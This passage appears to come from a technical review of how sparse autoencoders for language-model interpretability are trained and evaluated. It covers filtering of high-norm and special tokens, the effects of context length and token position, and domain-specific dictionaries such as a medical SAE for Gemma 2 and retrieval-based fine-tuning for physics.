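A norm filter removes high-norm activations wherever they occur. Ghosh and colleagues removed start tokens and any activation whose norm was more than 10 times a reference norm. Their diversity sampling favours high-norm activations, so without that filter it would probably have selected attention sinks first.

The right norm cutoff can change from layer to layer. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on Qwen3 8B. At layers 7 and 18, all three removed about 0.8% of activations, or roughly one per 128-token window. At layer 30, the highest cutoff removed nothing, and the first principal component still explained 75% of the variance.

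An SAE trained with filtering never learns to reconstruct the filtered activations. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with a norm filter but used them on every token, GPT-2's cross-entropy was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for an SAE trained without the filter. Filtering helped little or not at all on ordinary tokens. Unexplained variance outside PC1 fell from 13.6% to 13.4% in GPT-2 but rose from 27.8% to 34.3% in Qwen2.5 7B. Leaving the model's original activations in place at filtered positions would avoid the damage to predictions, but the SAE would then provide no information about those positions.

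### Rescaling each activation

Another option is to give all activations a similar norm. *ScopeSAE* (2026), which trains one SAE on activations from several layers, subtracts the mean of each activation's entries and divides by their standard deviation. It stores both statistics to undo the change later. Gemma Scope's single scaling factor, by contrast, preserves the relative differences in norm between tokens.

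Normalising each activation makes the SAE less accurate on activations with the largest norms, because a 1% error on a normalised sink becomes a large absolute error when the original norm is restored. In Delisle and Tan's tests, a similar method barely changed the results for GPT-2 and Pythia 1.4B. For Qwen2.5 7B, it raised unexplained variance outside PC1 from 32% to 47% and worsened the model's predictions.

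### Handling the large direction separately

Delisle and Tan propose removing PC1 from each activation, training the SAE on what is left, and adding PC1 back to the reconstruction. In the models with unstable top-50 latents, this raised the share of those latents with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also cut the error outside PC1 by 34% for Qwen2.5 7B, but by less than 5% for the other models.

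This method keeps every token, but it leaves PC1 out of the dictionary for all of them, so anything the model represents along that direction has no latent. It also needs one extra number per token, although giving the SAE one fewer latent to compensate preserved most of the improvement in the four models tested. The method helps little where PC1 holds little of the variance. At the last layer of Pythia 1.4B, where PC1 held 11% of the variance, 96% of the top-50 latents already had a match without the method.

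For an SAE that someone else trained, Delisle and Tan suggest excluding latents partly aligned with PC1 from the ranking. They removed those with a squared cosine similarity to PC1 of at least 0.01, which were at most 4% of the alive latents. Between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 then had a match, without retraining.

### What released SAEs do

The table shows how much the usual score understates the error outside PC1 in several public releases, according to Delisle and Tan. A ratio of 1 means no distortion.

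| Release | Treatment of large activations | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Drops start, end and padding tokens | 1.05 |
| Llama Scope | Drops start, end and padding tokens | 1.02 |
| OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 | Normalises each activation | 1.03 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Drops start, end and padding tokens | 2.1 |
| *Qwen-Scope*, tested on all tokens | Filters by norm during training | 98.8 |

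McDougall and colleagues trained Gemma Scope 2 with largely the same recipe as the first Gemma Scope, but the same exclusions left more distortion in the Gemma 3 model tested. Even in the first release, the ratio reached 1.56 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Delisle and Tan also cite *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), which found pairs of Gemma Scope latents that are active very often and point in opposite directions along PC1.

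The *Qwen-Scope* figure comes from running its SAEs on tokens they never trained on. With a norm filter, the ratio fell to about 1.03 at the early and middle layers. Anyone using these SAEs on ordinary text should therefore apply a similar filter, but *Qwen-Scope* doesn't state the norm cutoff it used.

### When special tokens hold the answer

A start token can't hold information about the text because it comes before it. The control tokens between a user's message and the reply come after the whole request, so the model can use them to store what it has computed about the request. The best refusal latents in the 2024 chat experiment were active on these tokens, so an SAE that never trains on them could lack the latents an auditor most wants.

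Filters can easily remove turn markers by accident. Some chat models use the same token to end a turn and to end a text, so a filter for end tokens also deletes the end of every user message. A filter based on the tokenizer's full list of special tokens may delete the other turn markers too. Norm filters are also risky, because line breaks are common in chat templates and, in some models, the first line break has a massive activation.

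A filter that removes a small share of activations can still remove every activation at a particular control token. If conversations average 400 tokens and each has one user message, the last control token before the reply makes up 0.25% of the corpus, so a filter that removes 0.8% of activations could delete every instance of it.

Reasoning models complicate the choice further. Goodfire normally sees unusually strong activations at the very start of a response, but in DeepSeek R1 it found them towards the end of the stock opening that begins "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Goodfire suspects that R1 treats this opening as part of the prompt. Dropping the first few tokens of the text would leave these activations in the data, while a norm filter might remove the point where the model moves from the prompt to its own reasoning. Nobody has shown that these tokens hold a decision,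 but filtering them out would make that harder to test.

There is still little evidence on template tokens. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) argues that these tokens store meaning in image generators, which are quite different from chat models. No published study seems to compare matched chat SAEs trained with and without control tokens. Repeating the refusal experiment with such SAEs would test the effect of those tokens and take few resources.

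Until then, trainers can check each template position before dropping it by running the model on varied requests and measuring how much the activation there changes, ignoring the few dimensions with massive values. If the activation is almost identical every time, an SAE has little to learn there. If it differs between harmful and harmless requests, the position belongs in the training data, and if its norm is large, it is better to handle PC1 separately than to delete the token.

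## Context length and token position

A token's activation depends on the text before it in the window, so window length is part of an SAE's training distribution, just as the text's subject and language are.

Most of the SAEs described so far were trained on windows of 64 to 1,024 tokens, but people use models on far longer inputs. For example, *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) trained models to use the command line. Most of its example transcripts fit within 32,768 tokens, and some were longer.

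### What a short window leaves out

When an SAE trains on windows of 1,024 tokens, the simplest way to handle a longer text is to keep the first window and drop the rest, as *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) did with every document. This would discard about 95% of a 20,000-token reasoning trace. Openings also have their own mix of concepts. The first 1,024 tokens of a reasoning trace restate the problem and try an approach, but seldom include the final check of the answer.

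The SAE that Cheng and colleagues trained on reasoning traces may have this gap. Its 108 million training tokens came in about 105,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. The dataset had 103,000 problems, so they probably kept about one sequence per trace.

The other option is to cut the whole trace into 20 windows. This keeps all the text, but the model processes each window separately, so no token has more than 1,023 tokens before it. In the original trace, about 95% of tokens have more than that, so the SAE receives activations for them that the model computed from much less context.

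Short windows also oversample beginnings:

| Treatment of the 20,000-token trace | Tokens used | Most tokens before any token | Share within 40 tokens of a window's start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,024 tokens only | 1,024 | 1,023 | 3.9% |
| Cut into windows of 1,024 | 20,000 | 1,023 | 4.0% |
| Cut into windows of 128 | 20,000 | 127 | 31.4% |
| One window | 20,000 | 19,999 | 0.2% |

Context length affects which latents an SAE learns, because some latents respond to token position. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes a GPT-2 latent that is active on 6% to 38% of tokens in the first 40 positions and almost never later. Cutting the trace into 128-token windows makes those positions about 150 times as common. If SAEs favor features that occur often in their training text, an SAE trained on short windows is more likely to learn latents for those positions.

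Many documents are shorter than the context window, so trainers often pack several documents into one window. This avoids padding and supplies activations from late positions, but those activations may still have little relevant context. If four 512-token articles share a 2,048-token window, the last token of the fourth article has 2,047 tokens before it, but only 511 come from its own article. Unless the pipeline blocks attention between documents, the other three articles also affect that token's activation.

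Trainers must also decide whether to put a start token at the front of every window. The token gives the model a consistent place for the high-norm activation described earlier. But when a window begins in the middle of a document, the token wrongly marks that point as the beginning. Our trace would have 157 start tokens if it were cut into 128-token windows, while a real conversation has only one.

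### The first evidence, from GPT-2

In 2024, researchers tested how a set of public SAEs for GPT-2 small performed on windows longer than those they were trained on. The SAEs covered the residual stream at each layer and were trained on OpenWebText in windows of 128 tokens. The researchers ran 100,000 tokens through the model in windows of 1,024 and measured the results at each position. They used the same corpus, which isolated the effect of length well.

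The SAEs behaved normally up to position 128. Beyond it, squared error and L0 (the number of active latents) rose steeply, as did the model's cross-entropy when reconstructions replaced the real activations. Performance degraded most in the early layers. The SAE for the embeddings was reliable only up to about the training length, while the one for the last layer was reliable up to about position 200.

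The same pattern appeared on two question-answering tests. On LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a short passage, reconstructions at early layers barely lowered accuracy. On the Children's Book Test, where each question follows 20 sentences of a story, they cut accuracy from 41.9% to about zero. Reconstructions at later layers preserved about two thirds of the original accuracy. The two tests differ in more than length, but if the early-layer SAEs were generally weak, accuracy would have fallen sharply on LAMBADA too.

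This result covers one small model and one training recipe, and GPT-2 handles position differently from most current models.

### Measurements on newer models

He et al. ran a similar test on Llama-3.1 8B. They took 166 documents longer than 8,192 tokens from L-Eval, a long-text benchmark, and cut them to that length. In the last 1,024 tokens, squared error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. Performance fell much less than in GPT-2, even though the test text was eight times as long as the training window in both cases.

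The 12% is a rough estimate of the effect of length. The L-Eval documents came from a different source than the training text, which could have raised the error by itself. The extra active latents probably lowered the error, so the gap might have been larger at a fixed L0. He and colleagues report that the decline levels off around 8,192 tokens, but the test ended there, and Llama-3.1 accepts about 128,000 tokens.

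Error also rises with position inside the training window. Lieberum and colleagues measured it at each position for SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, excluding special tokens. For the residual stream, error started near zero and rose quickly over the first few tokens, then more slowly towards a plateau. For attention outputs, it was nearly flat after 100 tokens. For MLP outputs, it peaked at about the tenth token and then fell slightly. A test of long inputs needs to compare error with the trend inside the window, because some increase would be normal even for an SAE trained on long text.

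Average scores can also change with window length for reasons unrelated to the SAE's quality. Delisle and Tan tested one public SAE for Pythia 160M on windows of three lengths. PC1 is again the direction in which activations vary most:

| Window | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained variance | Unexplained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 87.6% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| 512 tokens | 66.6% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
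| 2,049 tokens, packed | 33.0% | 11.9% | 17.8% |

The SAE's error outside PC1 fell slightly in the longest windows, although the usual score was five times worse. High-norm tokens are easy to reconstruct and make up a smaller share of a longer window, so they improve the average score less. This does not affect the GPT-2 result, since the researchers measured each position separately and left out the first.

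Public releases often report scores only for short inputs. McDougall and colleagues computed Gemma Scope 2's reconstruction scores on 1,024-token sequences, less than 1% of the context length the larger Gemma 3 models accept. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* also evaluated its SAEs on 1,024 tokens. *Qwen-Scope* does not give a window length in its description of training. Anyone using these SAEs on agent transcripts or long reasoning traces should first measure error and L0 by position.

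### Why reconstruction gets worse

Position encoding is the most obvious possible cause in GPT-2. The model adds a different learned vector to the token embedding at each of its 1,024 positions. An SAE trained on 128-token windows never receives the other 896 vectors during training. This would explain why the SAE for the embeddings failed right at the edge of its training window.

Position vectors are a less certain explanation for the failures in later layers. One of the GPT-2 researchers doubted it because activations there are about ten times as large as the embeddings, so the original position vector is only a small part of them. But the model can compute other position signals from that vector. The early-position latent described above came from layer 8 of 12, so GPT-2 still represents position at that depth.

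Llama, Qwen and Gemma models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates vectors inside the attention step, without adding anything to the embedding, so that attention depends on the distance between tokens. If every position number went up by 5,000, the activations would stay the same apart from rounding. A token's position therefore matters only through the text before it, which might be why Llama's SAEs declined so gently. But those SAEs also had longer training windows and a different design, so the comparison does not establish the cause.

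A change in activation norms could also cause errors by pushing latents across their thresholds. In GPT-2, however, norms were only slightly smaller at late positions, which seems too little to explain such a steep rise in error.

A third possibility is that later tokens have more features. Gao and colleagues suggested this after finding that later tokens were harder to reconstruct. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) offer some support in *Priors in Time*. They ran two language models on text from the Pile and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations (roughly, the number of independent ways they vary) at each position. It rose steadily with position in this text, but stayed nearly flat in artificial data whose statistics did not change over time.

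A TopK SAE uses the same number of latents, k, for token 10,000 as for token 10, so any extra features at the later token would show up as reconstruction error. Lubana and colleagues also prove that when k is no larger than the local dimension of the activations, an accurate SAE must switch between different sets of latents for nearly identical activations. The set of active latents can therefore change over a long text even when the model's activations barely change.

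The last possibility is that the dictionary lacks features that arise only in long contexts. An agent might represent that it has already tried a command, or that a new instruction contradicts one from 10,000 tokens earlier. Such a feature never occurs in 1,024-token windows, so training on them doesn't push the SAE to learn it. For safety work this would be the most serious cause, since an average score could hide it completely.

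The four explanations predict different results:

| Cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar position vectors | Error jumps at the edge of the training window, and replacing the position vector with a familiar one removes the jump |
| Changed norms | Rescaling activations to their usual norm removes the extra error |
| More features per token | Error rises gradually, inside the window too, and allowing more active latents reduces it |
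| Features found only in long contexts | Training on long windows reduces the error at the same L0 |

Another test would run the model on a 500-token passage from the end of a long document under three conditions: alone, after 10,000 tokens of unrelated text, and after the 10,000 tokens that actually precede it. If error rises as much with the unrelated text as with the real text, length is probably responsible. If it rises mainly with the real text, the cause is what the model has carried forward from the document. Repeating the test with a second SAE trained on long windows would show how much of the extra error comes from the training corpus.

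### The cost of longer windows

Longer windows need more computation per token because each token attends to more earlier tokens. For Llama-3.1 8B, the model's weights account for about 16 billion operations per token at any window length. Attention adds an average of roughly 0.3 billion in a 1,024-token window, 5 billion in a 20,000-token window and 34 billion in a 131,072-token window. The total per token is therefore about 30% higher at 20,000 tokens than at 1,024, and about three times as high at 131,072.

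The loss of variety in the training text may be a bigger problem. A billion training tokens can come from nearly a million documents at 1,024 tokens each, but from only 50,000 at 20,000 tokens each. Activations from the same document are highly correlated, so the SAE learns less from them than from the same number of activations from different documents. A shuffling buffer of a million activations would cover just 50 of the long documents, and a batch of 4,096 drawn from it would contain about 80 activations from each.

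To avoid this, a trainer could run the model on whole documents but keep a random 5% of the activations. A 20,000-token trace would then contribute 1,000 activations from all along its length. But collecting a billion activations this way means running 20 billion tokens through the model, which takes about 26 times as much computation as using 1,024-token windows and keeping every activation.

Mixing in a small share of long documents would take less compute. Suppose a feature appears once per 10,000 tokens after position 1,024 and never earlier. If 5% of the training tokens come from uncut 20,000-token traces, the feature appears about once per 210,000 tokens overall. Under the rule from the Claude SAEs, it would have an even chance of getting a latent in an SAE with about 210,000 alive latents. He et al. expect that a little more training on long text would be enough to adapt their SAEs,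 but they did not test this.

### Dictionaries that use earlier context

Other researchers have changed the SAE so that it does not treat each token separately. Lubana and colleagues split each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a new part, and require only the new part to be sparse. They did this because the activations of the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of an activation's variance. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lets latents carry some of their strength forward, so the decoder can reuse them on later tokens while only about 20 latents are newly active on each token.

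The number of active latents makes long transcripts hard to analyse, even if every reconstruction is good. With 128 active latents per token, a 20,000-token transcript produces 2.56 million activations to examine. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, train an SAE on the average activation over each turn of a conversation. If the transcript has 20 turns, with 128 active latents per turn, there are only 2,560 activations to examine.

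An SAE for turn averages needs to be trained on them, because a token-level SAE reconstructs them poorly. On Qwen2.5 7B, a token-level SAE had a normalised error of 0.162 on single tokens and 0.355 on turn averages. The SAE trained on averages had an error of 0.097 on them. SAEs trained on averages still need long training text. Der and colleagues trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, where turns averaged about 170 tokens, so most of their training examples probably came after far less text than a turn late in an agent's transcript.

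## Training a dictionary from scratch on one domain

Someone who studies a single subject can train a dictionary only on text about that subject. If the frequency argument holds, this dictionary can be much smaller than a general one and still cover the subject as well. For example, if 1% of a web corpus is medical text, a medical dictionary with 16,000 alive latents would be as likely to have a latent for a disease found only in that text as a general dictionary with 1.6 million.

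O'Neill and colleagues make the fullest case for this approach. They argue that general dictionaries use their latents for common, generic patterns, and that the field may need to rethink making those dictionaries ever larger.

### A medical dictionary for Gemma 2

They combined six public medical question-and-answer datasets into one corpus of about 195,000 examples and 50 million tokens. They then trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The SAEs for the smaller model had 16,384 or 65,536 latents, and those for the larger model came in seven widths from 16,384 to about a million. They compared these SAEs with Gemma Scope SAEs, which have the same design and learning rate and were trained on the same models.

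At every L0, the medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance than the Gemma Scope SAEs. O'Neill and colleagues don't say whether they mean percentage points or a relative increase. If a Gemma Scope SAE explained 70%, its medical counterpart would explain 85% to 90% if they mean percentage points, and about 80% to 84% if they mean a relative increase. Loss recovered was also consistently higher for the medical SAEs, though they show it only as curves.

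The medical SAEs did this with only 49 million training tokens each, while the Gemma Scope SAEs used 80 to 330 times as many. The data-budget experiments by Ghosh and colleagues suggest that 49 million tokens can be enough for good average scores, though most of the latents would differ from those of a longer run. The widest medical SAEs also had many more latents to train on the same small corpus.

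O'Neill and colleagues also applied the "dark matter" test. A linear function of the activation predicted less of the medical SAEs' error, as we would expect if they had learned features that Gemma Scope lacks. However, the variance that remained after adding the linear prediction to the reconstruction was higher for the medical SAEs. Some made-up numbers show how both can be true:

| | Gemma Scope SAE | Medical SAE |
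|---|---|---|
| Variance unexplained | 30% | 15% |
| Share of that error a linear map predicts | 60% | 10% |
| Variance still unexplained afterwards | 12% | 13.5% |

In this example, the medical SAE's whole advantage is in the linearly predictable part. That fits the argument for domain training but contradicts the description of the nonlinear remainder as smaller. The test also doesn't show that the medical SAEs gained new latents. If a Gemma Scope latent has the right direction but a threshold too high for medical text, the feature it misses will be linearly predictable too.

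### Infectious mononucleosis and the word "often"

The most vivid evidence is a pair of lists of latents. GPT-4o mini wrote an explanation of each latent, and a language model then used the explanation to predict which passages would activate it. These are some of the examples, with the F1 score of those predictions:

| Medical SAE | F1 | Gemma Scope SAE | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious mononucleosis | 1.00 | The word "often" | 0.98 |
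| The femur in orthopaedic injuries | 1.00 | Forms of the word "get" | 0.99 |
| Taste sensations | 0.94 | The articles "a" and "an" | 0.94 |
| Hair cells in the auditory system | 0.91 | Medical images and imaging | 0.91 |
| "Lapse", as in "prolapse" | 0.97 | Blocking and obstruction | 0.94 |

The medical latents are more useful to someone studying how Gemma answers clinical questions, but they aren't more predictable. Across all the examples that O'Neill and colleagues print, the average F1 is 0.95 for both SAEs. The two lists also include some similar kinds of latents. The medical SAE's "lapse" latent responds to a piece of a word, whether the text is about a heart valve or a uterus, and Gemma Scope has a latent for medical imaging.

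The two SAEs differ in width as well as training text. The medical SAE in the interpretability comparison had 65,536 latents, and the Gemma Scope SAE had 32,768. Wider dictionaries tend to have more specific latents even when the text stays the same. By the rule from the Claude SAEs, a concept has an even chance of a latent in the medical SAE if it appears about 750 times in the 49 million tokens. Mononucleosis plausibly appears that often in exam questions. For an even chance in the Gemma Scope SAE, it would have to appear about once per 33,000 tokens of general text, which is very implausible. The frequency argument therefore predicts the contrast, but Gemma Scope also includes an SAE with about a million latents for this layer of Gemma 2 9B. That SAE would have been a fairer comparison, and nobody seems to have searched it for mononucleosis.

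The scoring pipeline may also make Gemma Scope look more generic than it is. It scored at most 1,000 latents, each with at least 250 activating examples in the medical corpus. A general dictionary has thousands of latents for subjects that never appear in medical exams, so the latents that pass this threshold will tend to be ones for common words. The threshold also removes the rarest medical latents, which are the ones that domain training should add.

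*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a 2026 study of automated interpretability scoring, found that choices in the pipeline account for most of the variation in scores like these. One of its experiments changed the evaluation text from the Pile, on which its SAEs had trained, to Wikipedia and source code. The medical corpus resembled the training text of only one of the two SAEs compared here. Scoring both SAEs on medical and general text would show how much this affects their scores.

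O'Neill and colleagues also mention human evaluations in their abstract and say in their discussion that steering experiments gave more precise control over the model, but they report no results for either. In their section on future work, they list the downstream benefits of these latents as still to be tested.

### How much of the gain is medicine

O'Neill and colleagues trained the SAEs on nearly the whole corpus, then ran the interpretability pipeline on 49 million tokens of the same dataset. They describe no held-out portion. Any overlap between training and evaluation data may not have inflated the reconstruction scores much, because the SAEs trained on each activation about once and had little chance to memorise it. The contents of the corpus are a larger concern.

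About 94% of the examples come from MedMCQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Each example joins the question, the options, the answer and any explanation in a fixed order. O'Neill and colleagues chose this uniform format so that the SAE would need fewer latents for the structure of the text. But the repeated parts still count towards explained variance, and an SAE trained on 195,000 copies of a template can learn to reconstruct it almost perfectly.

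Suppose that the template makes up 15% of tokens, that every token has the same variance, and that the two SAEs score as follows:

| | Gemma Scope SAE | Medical SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Template tokens | 40% | 95% |
| All other tokens | 75% | 80% |
| Average | 70% | 82% |

Two thirds of the improvement would then come from the template and a third from the medical content. Scoring template tokens and medical tokens separately would show whether this is right.

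Special tokens could widen the gap further, since Gemma Scope's SAEs never trained on start or end tokens. O'Neill and colleagues dropped early positions for the linear-error test, but they don't make clear whether they excluded special tokens when measuring explained variance. If they didn't, even a few high-norm tokens would lower Gemma Scope's scores sharply, for reasons unrelated to medicine.

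Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend that SAE comparisons match the average sparsity, the data and the way the SAE is inserted into the model. A test of training text has to vary the text's subject, but it can hold the amount fixed. The 2024 chat experiment did so, and its gain on conversations was only about 6 percentage points, well below the 15% to 20% in the medical comparison. We would expect a smaller gain because conversations are more varied than exam questions, but the difference is large enough to suspect that the medical comparison varied something besides subject matter.

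The chat SAE also lost between 6 and 7 points on the Pile. O'Neill and colleagues report no scores on general text, so the equivalent drop for the medical SAEs is unknown.

A better test would be to train one SAE on 49 million tokens of web text and another on 49 million tokens of the medical corpus, using the same recipe and at least two seeds for each, and then compare them on held-out exam questions, clinical notes, medical journal articles and web pages. If the medical SAE kept its advantage on the notes and articles, it would have learned something about medicine in general, but if the advantage disappeared there, its dictionary would mainly be suited to exam questions. O'Neill and colleagues hope to train on about 2 billion tokens of medical papers and textbooks, which would make the corpus much less uniform.

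### Corpora that are too narrow

The widest medical SAE had about a million latents for 195,000 questions, or more than five per question. It is not clear what so many latents would represent. One researcher on the chat experiment guessed that an SAE trained on a very narrow corpus would use its spare latents for niche combinations of features.

The sparsity penalty explains why this could happen. Suppose an SAE pays λ for each active latent and has one latent for fever and one for children. When a token involves both, the two latents cost 2λ. A third latent that points along the sum of the two directions can reconstruct the same activation for λ, as long as both features have their usual strengths. If the pair occurs on a fraction q of tokens, the saving is:

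saving per token = qλ

In a broad corpus, a latent for an unlearned feature would usually reduce the training loss more than a latent for a combination of features. In a narrow corpus, the SAE may run out of unlearned features, which leaves combinations as the best use for any remaining latents. The dictionary might then have latents for fever in children, fever after surgery and fever with a rash, while the general fever latent stays inactive on all three. Someone who relied on the general latent to find mentions of fever would miss these cases.

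Average scores would not reveal the problem. When one latent represents a combination of concepts, the SAE can use another active latent for something else. It then explains more variance at the same L0, which is how O'Neill and colleagues measure success. They argue that domain training reduces this kind of splitting, but they don't measure it. They note that a standard test, which checks latents for the first letter of a word, would reveal little about medical concepts. A medical version could take a broad concept such as fever, list its common contexts, and count how often a single latent covers them all.

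The simplest remedy is a smaller dictionary. A 2024 experiment on Gemma 2B, *domain specific saes*, trained SAEs from scratch on textbook collections of only 1 to 10 million tokens each, in subjects such as high-school biology and college mathematics. These SAEs had an eighth as many latents as the general SAE in the same study. Smaller dictionaries also need less compute, which matters more as language models grow.

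Another option is to penalise latents whose directions overlap. *IRDS* (2026), which uses SAEs to choose training problems for reasoning models, adds a penalty on the squared dot product of every pair of decoder directions. A latent that combines two equally strong, perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each feature's own latent, so the penalty would discourage it. But features in superposition also overlap, and the penalty treats a redundant combination the same as a distinct feature that lies close to another.

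An SAE trained on a narrow corpus is also unlikely to learn features for anything outside it. A dictionary trained only on exam questions may have no latent for sarcasm, flattery or a user's distress, all of which could affect how a model answers a patient. Keeping a general dictionary and adding a domain-specific part avoids that loss. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) reports that such an addition changed scores on general text by less than 1%.

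### Other domains with a general dictionary for comparison

An appendix to *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) compares GPT-2 small SAEs trained on two corpora by how well they tell apart different senses of the same word. One set trained on WiC, a dataset of sentence pairs that share an ambiguous word, and the other on RedPajama, a broad web corpus. At all three dictionary sizes, the WiC SAEs had higher precision (fewer false alarms), but the RedPajama SAEs had higher recall (fewer misses), even though the test came from WiC's own domain.

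WiC is an extremely narrow corpus, with only a few thousand pairs of short sentences. The study lists 200,000 training steps with 8,192 activations each. If the WiC SAEs used those settings, they trained on every sentence thousands of times and had up to 98,304 latents. We would expect lower recall if their latents had become too specific, though the study doesn't test that explanation.

The language experiment in *Multilingual Steering by Design* is better controlled because it compared matched English-only and 21-language SAEs. Its translation results, described earlier, were mixed. In summarising English articles in five other languages, the multilingual SAEs did better than the English-only ones on Gemma, with smaller gains on Llama.

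*Multilingual Steering by Design* also compares newly trained SAEs with public releases, as O'Neill and colleagues do. At the two Gemma layers where the study's rule predicted that steering would work best, its multilingual SAEs beat Gemma Scope. At other layers, Gemma Scope was competitive and occasionally better. For Llama, the public Llama Scope SAEs gave negligible gains at every layer, which the study attributes partly to their mostly English training text. But the study's own English-only SAEs produced the requested language about as often as its multilingual ones did, so the main reason for Llama Scope's failure must be something else in its training recipe. A comparison with only the public release would have made the whole difference look like an effect of the languages in the corpus.

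Several dictionaries have been trained on mathematics, but there is little evidence that they beat general ones. *IRDS* trained a separate SAE for each of three models on about 20 million tokens from a collection of mathematical problems, which took between 18 and 72 minutes on eight GPUs. Cheng and colleagues trained theirs on solutions to a similar collection. Both studies had other aims, and their SAEs show that a mathematical dictionary takes little compute to train, but not whether it has latents that a general one lacks.

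Some evidence from medicine also suggests that a general dictionary can work in a specialized domain. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) ran a Gemma Scope 2 SAE on MedGemma-4B, a medical model that handles both images and text. The SAE explained 99.72% of the variance on 100 medical prompts and 99.74% on 100 general prompts, and it used slightly fewer latents on the medical ones.

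Scores that high are probably due largely to massive activations, which are common in Gemma 3 models. If 99% of the variance lay along one direction that the SAE reconstructed perfectly, the SAE would leave 28% of the remaining variance unexplained on medical prompts and 26% on general ones. Even then, the medical error is only about 8% larger, so medical text seems only slightly harder for this SAE than general text. The study didn't include a medical SAE, so it didn't measure how much better one would have done on the same prompts.

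## Adapting a general dictionary to a domain

Training a domain dictionary from scratch discards everything a general dictionary has already learned. A researcher can keep that work by starting from a general SAE and adapting it in one of four ways:

- Full fine-tuning continues to train all of the SAE's weights, using domain text.
- Extension keeps the existing latents fixed and trains new ones alongside them.
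- Stitching fine-tunes a copy of the SAE, finds the latents that changed most, and adds those to the original.
- Residual training leaves the original alone and trains a second, smaller SAE to reconstruct the first one's error.

The 2024 textbook experiment on Gemma 2B was an early comparison of small SAEs trained from scratch on textbooks, the general SAE fine-tuned on the same text, and small SAEs trained on the general SAE's error. Fine-tuning and training from scratch were slightly better at preserving the model's predictions on textbooks. But the fine-tuned latents hardly differed from the originals, especially in their encoder directions, so they were active on the same passages and would have had the same labels. Fine-tuning seems to have moved every latent slightly towards the subject without producing a latent for anything new.

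The SAEs trained on the error produced new latents that were less similar to the general ones and much rarer on web text. Two people rated random latents from both kinds of small SAE without knowing which SAE each latent came from. They rated the latents from SAEs trained on the error as more specific to mathematics or biology, and marked 22 of those 200 latents as particularly good, compared with 7 of the 200 from SAEs trained from scratch. The experiment used one model and at most 10 million tokens per subject, so the tradeoff between better reconstruction and newer latents could change with more text.

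### Finding more text about the domain

A researcher interested in a rare subject may have only a few pages of text about it. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) use a small sample like this to search a large corpus for similar text, then fine-tune a general SAE on the text they find. They call the result a Specialized SAE.

For physics, they used about 9,200 tokens of physics papers as seed text to search OpenWebText, the corpus on which the general SAE had trained, and retrieved 13.9 million tokens. The retrieved text was all from the SAE's original corpus, but physics was far more frequent in it than in the corpus as a whole, which, according to the frequency argument, should be enough to help.

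They compared three ways of searching:

- BM25 scores a document by the words it shares with the seed text. Rare words count for more, and the score corrects for repetition and document length.
- Contriever, a neural network, turns each text into a vector and ranks documents by cosine similarity to the seed text. It can match a passage on light bouncing off charged particles to a seed about photons and electrons, even if they share few words.
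- TracIn estimates how much training on a document would help the SAE reconstruct the seed text.

TracIn multiplies two gradients, which give the direction in which each text would change the SAE's weights:

score(z, z′) = ∇L(z) · ∇L(z′)

Here z is a candidate document, z′ is the seed text and L is the SAE's loss. A small training step on z, with learning rate η, changes the loss on z′ by about −η times this score, so training on a high-scoring document should lower the loss on the seed text. Calculating gradients for a whole corpus takes a lot of compute, so Muhamed and colleagues first used BM25 or Contriever to cut OpenWebText to 1% of its size, then ranked what remained with TracIn.

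They fine-tuned an SAE with 16,384 latents on each selection for 1,000 steps, then measured how well Gemma 2B predicted physics papers when the SAE's reconstructions replaced the model's activations. The baseline was the same SAE fine-tuned on ordinary OpenWebText, a better control than an untouched general SAE because it also had extra training. At L0 values from 60 to 140, averaged over three seeds, the two TracIn selections did best, followed by Contriever alone, BM25 alone and the baseline. Repeating the experiment with toxic text gave a similar order, even though the seed text was only 4,072 tokens.

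The methods ranked differently when tested on physics instructions instead of papers. BM25 and repeated training on the seed text both did poorly there. Both had helped on text that resembled the seed, so the SAE had probably learned the form of physics papers as well as their subject. The medical SAEs trained on exam questions were not tested on medical text in another form. Contriever alone stayed close to the best results, so the extra compute for TracIn may not be worthwhile.

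These scores are averages and don't show whether rare concepts gained latents. To check, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten output tokens that each latent's decoder direction most promotes, then counted how many of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The SAE fine-tuned on Contriever's selection covered more of the rare tokens than the baseline did, and many of these were physics terms.

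This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the lists depend only on decoder directions. In the textbook experiment, fine-tuning left the encoders almost unchanged. A latent's decoder direction could rotate far enough to promote "boson" while the latent stayed active on the same general text as before. The physics run was also short. At the stated batch size of 4,096 tokens, 1,000 steps would use about 4.1 million tokens, less than a third of what the search retrieved.

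### The tilted loss

Even on physics text, an ordinary loss favours the most common physics concepts. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to the examples that the SAE reconstructs worst:

tilted loss = (1/t) · log( (1/N) · Σ exp(t · Lᵢ) )

Lᵢ is the ordinary loss on example i, N is the number of examples in the batch, and t sets the strength of the tilt. The formula approaches the ordinary average loss as t approaches 0 and the largest loss in the batch as t grows.

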